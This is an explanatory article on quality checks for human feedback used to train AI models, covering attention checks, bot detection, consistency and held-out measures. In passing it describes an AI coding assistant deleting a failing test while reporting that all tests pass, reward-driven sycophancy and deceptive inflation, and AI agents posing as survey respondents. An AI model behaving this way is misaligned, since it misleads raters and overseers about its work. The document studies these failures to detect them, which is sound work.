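# Data-quality checks for human ratings used to train AI: attention, consistency and held-out validation

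## What self-report feedback is and how it goes wrong

Self-report feedback is what people say about an AI model's output or its effect on them, such as a satisfaction score from 1 to 5, a thumbs up under a reply, or a click on the better of two responses. Companies that build AI models collect this feedback in bulk and train the models on it, mostly through a family of methods called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Teams use data-quality checks to find out whether the feedback is fit for training. Many of these checks come from survey research, which has dealt with bored, careless and undecided respondents for decades.

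Anyone who gives self-report feedback is a rater. Some raters are paid annotators, who follow written instructions and usually work through a data vendor. Others are ordinary users who press a feedback button during a conversation. Cai and Li (2025) write in *Users as Annotators* that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but have no incentive to judge carefully and no duty to be consistent. The rated model is the AI model whose outputs the raters judge. Developers then train it on those judgements.

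### From a rating to a training signal

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert distinguishes ratings, which score one piece of text, from rankings, which put several in order. Developers mostly train on rankings. Typically, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers often reduce this mark to a win for A or B, even when the scale has eight points. Both answers may be wrong, in which case the rater has only picked the less bad one.

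These choices cover only the answers that raters saw, whereas training produces a stream of new ones. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose, and its predictions serve as the score in further training. The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

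Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and P(A over B) is the probability that a rater prefers A. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A scores 1 point higher, and 88% when A scores 2 points higher. The formula can also be inverted to convert a share of votes p into a score gap of ln(p / (1 − p)), so a 60% share corresponds to a gap of 0.41. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probability to the choices that raters made.

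Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer changes nothing. The formula also forces all answers into one order. If raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can fit those preferences. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out that a single score also has to represent helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and whatever else influenced the rater.

A single reaction can also be used as a score. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the heart emoji in its chatbot this way. Meta labelled each response 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 if not, and trained a model to predict the label. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so Meta raised the share of hearts to 10% in a training set of a million examples. A missing heart therefore counts against a response, whether the user disliked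 it or never leaves hearts.

The last stage is training the rated model itself. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely. Developers usually combine several signals with different weights. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and tried 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts. Developers also commonly add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. A weaker penalty increases optimisation pressure, the push towards whatever scores well.

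Ratings also shape a model less visibly, through the selection of training data and the choice of which version to launch. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta produces its social chat models. Reward models trained on annotators' choices supply the score in reinforcement learning, pick out examples for further training and help to decide which version to deploy. A separate model that predicts thumbs up helps to select training examples, and the developers also monitor scores from models of this kind when they check a new version before deployment. OpenAI compares thumbs up and thumbs down between versions in a small trial before launch. The reward, the data filters and the choice between versions together determine what a model is optimised for, so a team that keeps a satisfaction score out of the reward but launches whichever version scores highest on it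 has still optimised for satisfaction.

### Four faults in an answer

**No effort.** Survey researchers call it careless responding when people fail to read an item or process its content properly, so that their answers, according to *More than just noise*, do not reflect where they actually stand. Careless answers don't always look random. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* lists straight-lining (giving every question the same answer) alongside inconsistent and random responses. In pairwise comparison, the effect depends on the interface. If a rater always clicks the left-hand answer, their votes are split randomly between the models when the software shuffles the sides, but all go to one model when that model always appears on the left.

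**No stable opinion.** A rater can read both responses carefully and still have no settled view of which is better. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish two versions of this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. A non-attitude is a rating with no preference behind it, given only because the form requires one. Routine greetings, for example, give a rater little to prefer. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant, so a different wording or order can change the choice.

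One reasonable defence of training on unstable answers is that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which a statistical model can learn. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the rater is weighing real considerations differently on different occasions. They object that the same instability can come from having no preference, or from surface wording and presentation order, which a model should not learn. They also think that most raters have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, so the problem should occur mainly in ambiguous and value-laden tasks.

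**A rating may not come from a person.** A script can click through a rating task, and an AI model can read both answers and give a plausible reason for its choice. The resulting ratings may be attentive, consistent and even sensible, but they aren't evidence of what a person thinks.

**Sincere but wrong.** The hardest case is a real, careful rater who holds a firm but mistaken opinion, because the output was misleading or the rater could not see the outcome. Someone who judges a coding assistant by its closing summary will approve of "all tests pass" without knowing that the assistant deleted the failing test. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) models this mathematically as RLHF with raters who observe only part of what happened. If developers assume that the raters saw everything, training can favour making results look better than they are (which the paper calls deceptive inflation) or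 spending effort on making good work visible at the expense of the work itself (overjustification). Knowing exactly what the raters could see does not always solve the problem, because the same feedback may fit several accounts of what they want.

### Random error and shared error

How much harm a fault does depends on whether the errors point in the same direction. Suppose, for simplicity, that 1,000 raters all compare the same two answers from the rated model. Answer A is correct, and answer B is wrong but flattering. 800 of the raters are careful, and 60% of them choose A. The table shows how the result changes with the behaviour of the other 200.

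| The other 200 raters | Expected share for A | Score gap in A's favour |
|---|---|---|
| read carefully | 60% | 0.41 |
| toss a coin | 58% | 0.32 |
| always choose the flattering answer | 48% | −0.08 |

The middle row follows a simple model from Cai and Li, in which a rater chooses A with probability ½ + η(p − ½), where p is the share of fully attentive raters who would choose A and η is the rater's attentiveness, from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for full care. Inattention pulls the result towards 50%, which weakens the signal but does not reverse it. Random error shrinks as more raters take part, with the standard error of A's share falling from 4.9 percentage points with 100 raters to 1.6 with 1,000 and 0.5 with 10,000.

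In the bottom row, if there were 100,000 raters in the same proportions, A's share would settle very close to 48%, and the team would be nearly certain of the wrong answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives the general rule. If a fraction f of the judgements comes from raters whose probability of choosing A has moved by δ, the overall share moves by f × δ, regardless of the number of raters. Here f is 0.2 and δ is −0.6, which gives the drop of 12 points.

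They are concerned about strain, and propose the untested hypothesis that raters who work for long periods on distressing material come to prefer comforting answers. A separate problem is that raters who share a vendor, a schedule and a stream of material may make the same errors. If the 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of a group, the standard correction is 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1 = 20.9, so they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. On an evenly split pair, the standard error rises from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points. The 0.1 is only an illustration, because nobody has directly measured this correlation among people who rate AI models.

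Real programmes usually show each pair to a few raters rather than 1,000, and the reward model averages across pairs that have features in common. Random ratings mostly cancel out because they don't correlate with any feature of the text, though a reward model with too little data can still learn chance patterns. If raters share a weakness for flattery, the reward model learns to score flattering responses higher.

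Training then amplifies that value. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised version of training in which a single number, β, represents optimisation pressure. Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(β × score), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. A trait becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with those multipliers across the starting model's answers.

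Suppose raters lean slightly towards flattery, choosing the flattering answer 53% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this preference into a score gap of 0.12. Suppose also that one in ten of the starting model's answers is flattering, and that answers differ in score only through this trait. The share of flattering answers rises from 10% to 11% at β = 1, to 27% at β = 10 and to 55% at β = 20. Most answers are then flattering, even though the raters' lean was only three percentage points, which a team could easily overlook in its data. Something similar happens when developers draw many answers and keep the highest-scoring one. If the starting model never flatters, this kind of reweighting cannot introduce flattery.

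### Two places where a capable model matters

Because a capable AI model can do the rater's job, a paid annotator who wants to finish early can paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its output. The resulting rating is faulty because no person made the judgment.

A capable model can also cause problems when it is the one being rated. Training makes it better at producing whatever raters score highly, which may include a confident tone or a reassuring account of work they cannot inspect. Experiments have found such models misleading raters who were paying attention. Verifying that 1,000 raters are separate people, each doing their own work, would therefore rule out chatbot stand-ins but would not solve this second problem.

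### The checks in order

In the programme with 1,000 raters, a team would work through the checks roughly as follows.

| Step | What the team does | Fault it targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attention | Plants instructed-response items, which tell the rater what to select; trap questions, such as whether the rater has visited the International Space Station; and known-answer items, ordinary tasks whose right answer the team settled in advance | No effort |
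| 2. Personhood | Looks for signs that a script or an AI model gave the answer | No person behind it |
| 3. Self-consistency | Shows repeat items to the same rater, and looks for circular triads (A over B, B over C, C over A) | No stable opinion; random clicking |
| 4. Inter-rater agreement | Measures how often different raters give the same item the same answer, usually corrected for chance | No stable opinion; unclear instructions |
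| 5. Removal | Decides whose answers to drop, on the evidence of steps 1 to 4 | The first three faults |
| 6. Held-out measure | Compares the gain in ratings with an outcome measured independently and kept out of the optimised signal | Sincere but wrong |

The order matters because the later statistics are easy to misread if earlier faults haven't been fixed. A rater who clicks the same side every time can agree with themselves perfectly on repeat items, and fifty accounts running the same chatbot can look like a consensus. Step 4 also catches differences in interpretation that step 3 misses. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative and another takes to mean emotionally supportive. Each rater may be entirely consistent, so the difference shows only when the team compares them. The team reads the held-out measure last but has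 to choose it before training begins, or it may end up guiding the choice between versions.

The 200 raters who were misled by the flattering answer would probably pass the first five steps, because they read the text, are people, repeat their choices and agree with one another. Only a known-answer item that also offers a flattering wrong answer, or an outcome measured by other means, would expose the error.

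Ordinary users are harder to check than paid annotators. Cai and Li note that a platform does not control what its users ask and cannot require them to judge the same thing twice, so it cannot use known-answer items or repeat items to check a thumbs up given mid-conversation.

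## Checking that raters read what they rate

An attention check is an item that a rater should get right if they are reading and trying. Passing is stronger evidence of attention when the right answer takes more work. Shamon and Berning (2020), in *Attention Check Items and Instructions in Online Surveys*, use a standard account of how people answer questions: a respondent takes in the question, recalls the relevant information, forms a judgement and matches it to one of the options. Some checks need only the first step, so passing them is not evidence that a rater carries out the other three.

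### Four kinds of check

Instructed-response items are the least demanding attention checks. In Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020), the item ended, "If you are paying attention, please choose Silver below." The respondent has nothing to recall or judge, so a pass shows only that they read the instruction.

Teams can make such items more demanding by tying them to the material raters are supposed to read. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), annotators labelled German TikTok comments for hate speech, and each check tested whether they were reading the comments by telling them which answers to give to both questions. In *ConVAWG* (2026), a project on synthetic conversations about violence against women and girls, an on-screen notice quoted one line of the dialogue, and the annotator had to tick the box next to that line. An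 annotator can do this by matching the words, without following the conversation. In the programme with 1,000 raters, the team could put a sentence in the middle of answer B telling the rater to mark "A is slightly better", so that any rater who passes has read at least that far.

Trap questions rely on facts about the rater's life. Shamon and Berning give the example "I was born on February 30th", which a researcher used in 1989. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) asked whether people used Fizzypress, a social media platform that does not exist. A conscientious respondent goes through all four steps to answer, but anyone who says "No" to everything also passes. Trap questions are also separate from the rating task, so although they can expose a person who will claim anything to qualify for paid work, they can't show that someone who truthfully denies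 using Fizzypress then reads answers A and B.

Known-answer items use the rating task itself. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected preferences about where to place adverts in a chatbot's answers. Among the ordinary questions, they asked which version showed the advert earlier. A rater who guesses has an even chance of being right, so the researchers also compared the advert text each rater submitted with the real sentence and required a similarity ratio above 0.8. They collected new annotations to replace any record that failed either check.

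Preference data often has no true label, as Cai and Li point out, so teams are left with very lopsided comparisons as attention checks. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Community Alignment, a preference dataset collected by Meta. The prompt requests an essay for a high school science project. One response is an essay, and the others are a recipe, a joke and a text about booking a Mediterranean cruise. *Play Favorites* (2025) used answers written to deserve a low rating on one particular quality, and annotators in the final dataset got over 97% of these items right. A rater can reject a recipe from its first line, so passing such a check shows that they can tell a reasonable answer from a plainly bad one, but not that they would read two plausible answers to the end.

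A harder check is to plant an error in an ordinary answer. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. They were also supposed to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, a condition that made the bugs noticeably subtler even though OpenAI did not strictly enforce it. A rater who finds such a bug has read the answer and understood it well enough to see what is wrong. Missing the bug is much weaker evidence of inattention, because a careful reader may lack the knowledge to recognise it.

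### Choosing a threshold

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 raters are careless. This matches the best guess in Curran (2016), *Methods for the detection of carelessly invalid responses in survey data*, a review that puts the average at around 10%. Each rater answers three instructed-response items with five options. Careful raters pass each item 97% of the time, because careful people sometimes slip, and careless raters guess, so they pass 20% of the time. If q is the chance of passing one item, then:

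P(at least one failure) = 1 − q³

P(at least two failures) = 1 − q³ − 3q²(1 − q)

| Rule | Careless raters flagged (of 100) | Careful raters flagged (of 900) | Careful raters as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail one or more | 99 | 79 | 44% |
| Fail two or more | 90 | 2 | 3% |
| Fail all three | 51 | 0 | under 1% |

Requiring two failures is clearly better here. It leaves about ten careless raters among the remaining 908, and if they answer at random, they lower a 60% share of votes by about a tenth of a percentage point. The one-failure rule removes nine more careless raters but also 76 additional careful ones. Adding items helps more than making the rule stricter. With five items and a two-failure rule, the team would flag 99 careless and 8 careful raters.

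Removing raters after a fixed number of failures stops working when they stay for a long time. A careful rater who sees 100 checks will fail three on average, and a two-failure rule would remove about 80% of such raters. A percentage threshold avoids this problem but can be strict when there are few checks. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* required 80% accuracy, so one annotator who passed two of three checks (67%) had to leave. With three checks, an 80% threshold removes anyone who fails once, which would flag 79 careful raters in the example above.

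All these figures assume that careless raters guess at random and independently on each item, but a 2020 Pew Research Center study of 62,639 respondents gives good reason to doubt that. The study classed respondents as bogus if they reported living outside the country, gave several irrelevant written answers, took the survey more than once, or approved of everything regardless of the question. Of these bogus respondents, 84% still chose "Silver" as instructed. If the 100 careless raters also passed each item 84% of the time, the one-failure rule would flag 41 of them and the two-failure rule only 7. The rules would still flag 79 and 2 careful raters, respectively, so the one-failure rule would remove almost twice as many careful raters as careless ones.

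Failures may also be correlated. If the same 16 raters fail every item and the other 84 pass them all, any rule flags those 16, and adding more items of the same kind changes nothing. A rater who always clicks the first option passes all three checks if the team always puts the correct answer first, but at most one if the correct answer is in a different position each time. Varying the position takes no extra effort and ensures that the two-failure rule catches this behaviour.

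### Wording that confuses honest raters

The other assumption was that careful raters pass 97% of the time, but the pass rate depends heavily on the item. Shamon and Berning list failure rates from 3.5% to 46% in earlier research, and mention one study with a rate as high as 78%. That study used a screener, which puts the instruction on how to answer inside a relatively long introduction. Differences between samples may explain some of this range, but it is hard to believe that three quarters of a sample were careless in any useful sense. Mercer warns that many attention checks both miss bogus respondents and confuse legitimate ones.

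One confusing item can cause many more careful raters to be flagged. If 20% of careful raters misread one of the three items in the example, the one-failure rule flags 223 careful raters instead of 79, and the two-failure rule flags 11 instead of 2.

Honest people can give the wrong answer by mistake. Mercer asked respondents whether they had received payments from the United States Railroad Administration, a real agency that closed in 1920, and 9% said they had. Most of them were probably not telling the truth, but a retired railway worker might have confused it with the agency that pays their pension. Such a mistake is less likely with Fizzypress because nobody can have used it.

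In preference tasks, a check can also fail raters who are paying attention. Zhang and colleagues told annotators to rely solely on their personal preferences, so someone who preferred the joke to the science essay would have followed the instructions and failed the test. *Play Favorites* reduced this risk by tying each bad answer to a particular quality. "Which answer addresses the request?" has a defensible correct answer, unlike "Which do you prefer?" A team can also try its items on a few people it trusts and drop any item that several of them fail.

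### How many checks, and where

Checks take up paid time. If 1,000 raters each make 100 judgements, ten checks per 100 items use 10,000 judgements, and three per 100 use 3,000. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* reduced the frequency as annotators proved reliable, from about 10 per 100 items in the qualification test to 5 in the pilot and 3 in the main round, with at least two checks per annotator in each phase. The six remaining annotators passed 83% to 100% of the checks across all phases, and all of them in the main round.

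In the qualification test, another annotator passed the attention checks but, on one of the two questions, agreed with the others only slightly more often than chance. This annotator evidently read the comments but interpreted them differently.

A single check measures attention at one moment. Shamon and Berning distinguish people who fail one of several checks, who may have lost interest at that point, from people who fail them all. Checks therefore need to appear throughout a session and at irregular intervals, since a rater who learns that every tenth item is a check can concentrate only on those items. An explicit label, such as the "ATTENTION CHECK" used in *ConVAWG*, reveals the check but makes confusion less likely. *ConVAWG* also set a lenient limit, under which annotators faced exclusion only after more than two failures.

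Researchers disagree about how attention checks affect later answers. Pew Research Center noted in 2020 that some methodologists advise against the checks because of evidence that they harm those answers. Shamon and Berning tested this by randomly assigning respondents to questionnaires with or without checks, in one panel that offered monetary rewards and another that did not. They compared how many people gave up, how many questions they skipped and how well the answers measured the underlying attitudes. They found that the checks motivated respondents. Earlier studies mostly found either a benefit or no effect. On this evidence, the fear of annoying raters is a weak reason to leave checks out, though the studies looked at surveys, not long shifts of comparing AI answers.

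Published studies often report no checks on their ratings. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) surveyed papers that used people to evaluate long AI-generated texts. Only 6% reported filtering the data with attention checks or similar methods, and 22% reported a procedure to ensure annotation quality.

### Trap questions compared with other screens

The best recent test of trap questions is one that Mercer, a methodologist at Pew Research Center, published in August 2026. Mercer compared three ways of screening out bogus respondents in an online opt-in survey, which 11,114 American adults completed in November 2024. Opt-in means that respondents signed themselves up rather than being drawn at random from the population.

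The first screen was a set of four trap questions. Besides Fizzypress and the railway agency, Mercer asked about the International Space Station, which 10% said they had visited, and about service on a Polar-class icebreaker, of which only two were built. One "Yes" flagged a respondent. The second screen was Sentry, a commercial prescreening service from CloudResearch that combines a few questions before the survey with automatic checks of the device, location and browser. For this test, Mercer let respondents who failed Sentry continue, to see what removing them would have done. The third screen was voter-file matching. Respondents gave their name and address, and Mercer kept only those who matched a record in a national voter database.

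Mercer could not directly observe which respondents were bogus, so the comparison relies on signs of bogus answers. One is yea-saying, measured as the share of people who answered "Yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, many of them about uncommon things. Another is the primacy effect, which is how much more often people choose an answer when it comes first in the list. Mercer also looked for written answers that were gibberish, irrelevant or probably written by an AI model.

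| Screen | Respondents removed | Yea-saying | Average primacy effect | Problematic written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 7 points | 12% |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 3 points | 7% |
| Prescreening | 48% | 2% | 4 points | 5% |
| Voter-file matching | 64% | 12% | 9 points | almost unchanged |

The fall in yea-saying from 7% to 1% is partly built into the method, because the trap questions flag people for answering "Yes" and the remaining respondents are bound to say it less often. The primacy effect, which fell by more than half, is a fairer test because the order of options is unrelated to the traps. Trap questions also removed far fewer people than prescreening did.

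Voter-file matching made the data worse because it mostly removed people who were answering properly. About half of the respondents declined to give their name and address, and only 3% of those who declined were yea-sayers, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Meanwhile, some bogus respondents supplied details good enough to match a record, possibly somebody else's. Matching can still help pollsters who want to know a person's voting history, but it doesn't test whether that person is paying attention. A team that required its raters to upload identity documents could make the same mistake.

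The survey also shows that bogus answers can lean in one direction. People who gave ten or more "Yes" answers reported voting for Donald Trump over Kamala Harris by 30 points, although the order of the candidates was random. In an earlier Pew study that asked about the 2020 election, similar respondents favoured Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points. Mercer's explanation is that many of them name the winner. Before screening, the candidates were tied at 48% in the 2024 sample, because bogus Trump votes offset an excess of Harris voters among the genuine respondents. All three screens shifted the result towards Harris, away from the actual result, which is one reason to be careful about removing respondents.

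Mercer's respondents earned small rewards on a survey marketplace, whereas many raters of AI models work for a vendor at an hourly rate. The share of bogus respondents therefore doesn't carry over to those raters. In Pew Research Center's 2020 study, that share ranged from 1% in panels recruited by post to 7% in a crowdsourced sample.

### Speed and identical answers

Some signs of carelessness can be checked without adding special items. Curran describes response time as perhaps the most widely used sign, on the assumption that nobody can answer properly in less than some minimum time. Long-string analysis measures each person's longest run of identical answers.

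For pairwise comparison, the minimum time should depend on the length of the text. Reading two 200-word answers takes a minute at 400 words per minute, which is fast for careful reading. A vote after ten seconds suggests that the rater did not read both, though they may have had a good reason if one answer was in the wrong language or broke off after a sentence. Repeated fast votes on long, closely matched answers are better evidence of skipped reading than a single fast vote. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of what AI agents should keep private, used annotation time only to remove clearly rushed cases.

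Speed checks miss most bogus respondents. Pew Research Center flagged anyone who finished in under three minutes, when the median was seven, and 87% of bogus respondents passed. Raising the limit to four minutes increased the share of all respondents flagged from 1.5% to 5.6%, but 75% of bogus respondents still passed. In the crowdsourced sample, the bogus respondents were slower than everyone else, with a median of 701 seconds against 489. Other researchers have suggested that some such respondents struggle with English or work on several tasks at once. The speed limit and the "Silver" item together missed 76% of the bogus respondents.

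The threshold for flagging a run of identical answers should grow with the number of tasks. Suppose the software shuffles the two sides, so that a careful rater is equally likely to choose left or right each time. Over 500 comparisons, about 38% of careful raters will choose the same side ten times in a row at some point. Only about one in 2,000 will have a run of 20. Without shuffling, a long run may mean only that one model is better.

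### How often raters catch planted errors

The checks so far are easy for anyone who is paying attention. Planted errors show how many mistakes attentive raters catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed the judgements of an AI system that scores teaching videos, and some of the judgements contained planted errors. Even these experts caught only 44% of the errors, and they objected to 10% of the correct judgements. They caught larger errors more often, finding 29% when the score was off by 2 points, 41% at 3 points and 55% at 4 points.

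Doctors did no better in a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025). According to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the errors.

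Carelessness probably explains some of these misses, but McAleese and colleagues' study of code review shows that it is far from the only cause. The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who produced training data for ChatGPT, reported a median of five years' Python experience, and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example. They could run the code and look things up, but AI critics based on GPT-4 still caught many more of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap to the contractors making fewer comments, to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and to the difficulty of some bugs, in that order.

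OpenAI also had contractors review answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When an AI critic flagged a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique in hand, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, 6% received similarly poor ratings. Some of this difference may come from selection, since the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had flagged a problem.

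A team that uses planted errors therefore shouldn't score them like instructed-response items. If careful raters catch 44% of them, a rule that removes anyone who misses at least two of three would remove 59% of careful raters, or about 531 of the 900. Planted errors are better for estimating a whole group's catch rate. With three per rater, 1,000 raters give 3,000 results, and the standard error is about 1 percentage point if the results are independent. For a single rater, even 20 planted errors would give a standard error of 11 points.

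Raters can catch planted errors without reading carefully. Someone who objects to everything catches every one, so the team has to include unaltered answers and report false alarms too. In a pairwise task, guessing also inflates the result. Suppose raters compare an answer with a copy that contains a planted error, and 72% choose the clean version. If those who missed the error split evenly between the two, the share who noticed it is 2 × 0.72 − 1, or 44%.

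It is also unclear how far a catch rate for planted errors applies to the mistakes that models make on their own. McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs were more severe on average, and harder to catch, than natural bugs that contractors had already detected. But natural bugs that have been detected are easier to catch than those that were missed, and nobody has a list of the missed ones. A catch rate measured before training may also not hold afterwards if the rated model learns to make errors that attentive raters miss.

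### Combining the checks

Because each method misses so much, Curran recommends using several in series, each to remove the kind of carelessness it detects best. The methods often flag different people, and a person flagged by one is sometimes less likely to be flagged by another. For example, a rater who always clicks the same side looks consistent. Ward and Meade (2023), in *Dealing with Careless Responding in Survey Data*, also set out several levels of screening rather than one standard procedure.

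Community Alignment is a well-documented example of such a combination in preference data. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, whom a vendor paid between $28 and $90 an hour. Each annotator began with ten training tasks. Attention tests like the science essay made up 9.4% of these tasks, and annotators who failed two or more tests were removed. Annotators received about one test each on average, so the rule could only remove those who received more than one.

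Zhang and colleagues organised annotators into queues of 500 from a single country and language, and applied the pass threshold to each queue as a whole rather than to each person. A queue could start the main work only after passing at least 85% of its attention tests. It could reach 85% even if one in six annotators, or about 83 people, clicked at random. This assumes that careful annotators pass 97% of the tests and that a random click on one of four responses is right 25% of the time.

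Written justifications covered some of what the tests missed. During training, annotators had to explain every choice, and auditors graded the explanations in a random sample of over 1,000 conversations as low, medium or high quality. At least 85% of a queue's explanations had to be medium or high. In the main phase, the team requested explanations for 28% of annotations and removed people who repeatedly wrote poor ones. A specific explanation is good evidence of reading because it concerns the answers the rater compared, including close pairs with no known correct choice. It does not prove that the stated reason led to the choice, since a rater can click first and find a reason afterwards.

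Reading explanations takes a lot of time, and some teams now automate part of it. *PrivacyAlign* used an AI model to score how specific each explanation was, then manually reviewed annotators with many low scores. If the review confirmed a problem, all of that person's annotations were deleted.

Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 annotators who had failed multiple quality or performance checks, about one for every ten who contributed to the dataset. The count doesn't measure how many careless annotators remained. Some removals in the main phase were for reasons that had little to do with inattention, including copying and pasting explanations and suspected use of AI tools to write them.

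## Checking that a person gave the answer

Passing an attention check no longer shows that a person gave the answer. These checks separate careful people from careless ones, but an AI model processes every word and follows the instruction. Westwood reported in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), that an AI respondent passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials.

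The careful raters in the earlier example passed each instructed-response item 97% of the time, so a pass is now, if anything, slight evidence that an AI model gave the answer. Suppose an AI model answers for 20 of the 1,000 raters and the other 980 are careful people. If the team removes anyone who fails any of three items, it will remove about 86 of the careful people and probably none of the raters who use AI, whose share will rise from 2.0% to 2.2%.

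### How often AI supplies the answer

The most direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which examined what people typed into ChatGPT while taking part in paid studies on Prolific, a British company that recruits participants for online research. The 408 participants used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories and, later, their Prolific records. An AI classifier labelled every exchange that took place during a study according to whether ChatGPT had supplied any of what the participant was asked to provide. On a sample of 100 submissions, its labels matched a human annotator's 88% of the time.

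ChatGPT had helped with 7,100 of 712,930 submissions (1.00%), and the rate showed no detectable increase between December 2022 and February 2026. Of the 408 people, 68% had used it at least once, but few used it often. The 21 people who used it most (the top 5%) accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the rate would have been 0.40%.

About 55% of the assisted submissions included help with a subjective or personal answer, such as a preference or an evaluation, and 53% included help with a choice, a rating or another answer from a fixed range. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, compared with 99.7% of the rest. For 60 of the assisted submissions with a payment decision, the study's instructions had explicitly banned AI, and the researchers paid for all 60.

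The 1% could be too low or too high. The study covers one platform and one chatbot, and about three quarters of the participants also used another AI service more than once a month, so it may have missed some AI use. It may also overstate AI use, because weekly ChatGPT users may rely on AI more than other Prolific workers do and the count includes help that a study allowed. The participants were also volunteers. Those who declined to share their Prolific records had used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed, but most of the people eligible to donate their chats never did, and an account run entirely by software would be very unlikely to donate them.

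### The dispute over prevalence

Studies of single surveys have found much higher rates. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin asked 250 people about drones and privacy (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). The share who showed signs of using AI for a written answer ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. People are more likely to use AI on open questions, so the Prolific figure is compatible with a 1% average across all kinds of studies.

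The public argument is about a more drastic problem, AI agents that operate the browser and complete whole studies. In February 2026, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues reported in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* that several of 39 Prolific participants in a reaction-time experiment had responded much like simulated bots. Westwood and Frederick replied in the same journal that AI contamination of surveys was "real and substantial". They had audited one platform, using typing speed and pasting as signs of AI, according to *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). Chetverikov objected in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026) that unusual reaction times do not imply bots. Van der Stigchel and colleagues conceded in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable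 to agentic AI* that their markers were insufficient, but they stood by the warning in their title.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood's 2025 paper and much of the related literature conflate three cases: a person who asks a chatbot for help, an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that operates on a platform with no person involved. They argue that Westwood's experiment demonstrated only the second. An agent on a platform such as Prolific would also need a credible account history and have to pass checks on its device and its behaviour across many studies. They add that Westwood withheld the code, and that Westwood and Frederick did not publish their questionnaire, sampling or analysis. PNAS rejected the reply in May 2026. One of its authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company.

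Gordon and Rothschild, who helped write the reply, also worked with colleagues on *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), a study that tried to count AI agents among 5,200 respondents recruited from ten platforms. Their detector flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged answers were poor, more like the work of old scripted bots than of a chatbot. The researchers concluded that differences in quality between human respondents are a much bigger problem than AI agents.

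According to Gordon, Prolific's detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI in a trial and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But the 125 came from four commercial AI products and one agent that Prolific built itself, so the trial provides little evidence of how well the detector would catch agents that someone else has designed to avoid detection. Prolific had also funded the study. Westwood, who had declined an invitation to collaborate, told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and that outsiders could not verify it (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026).

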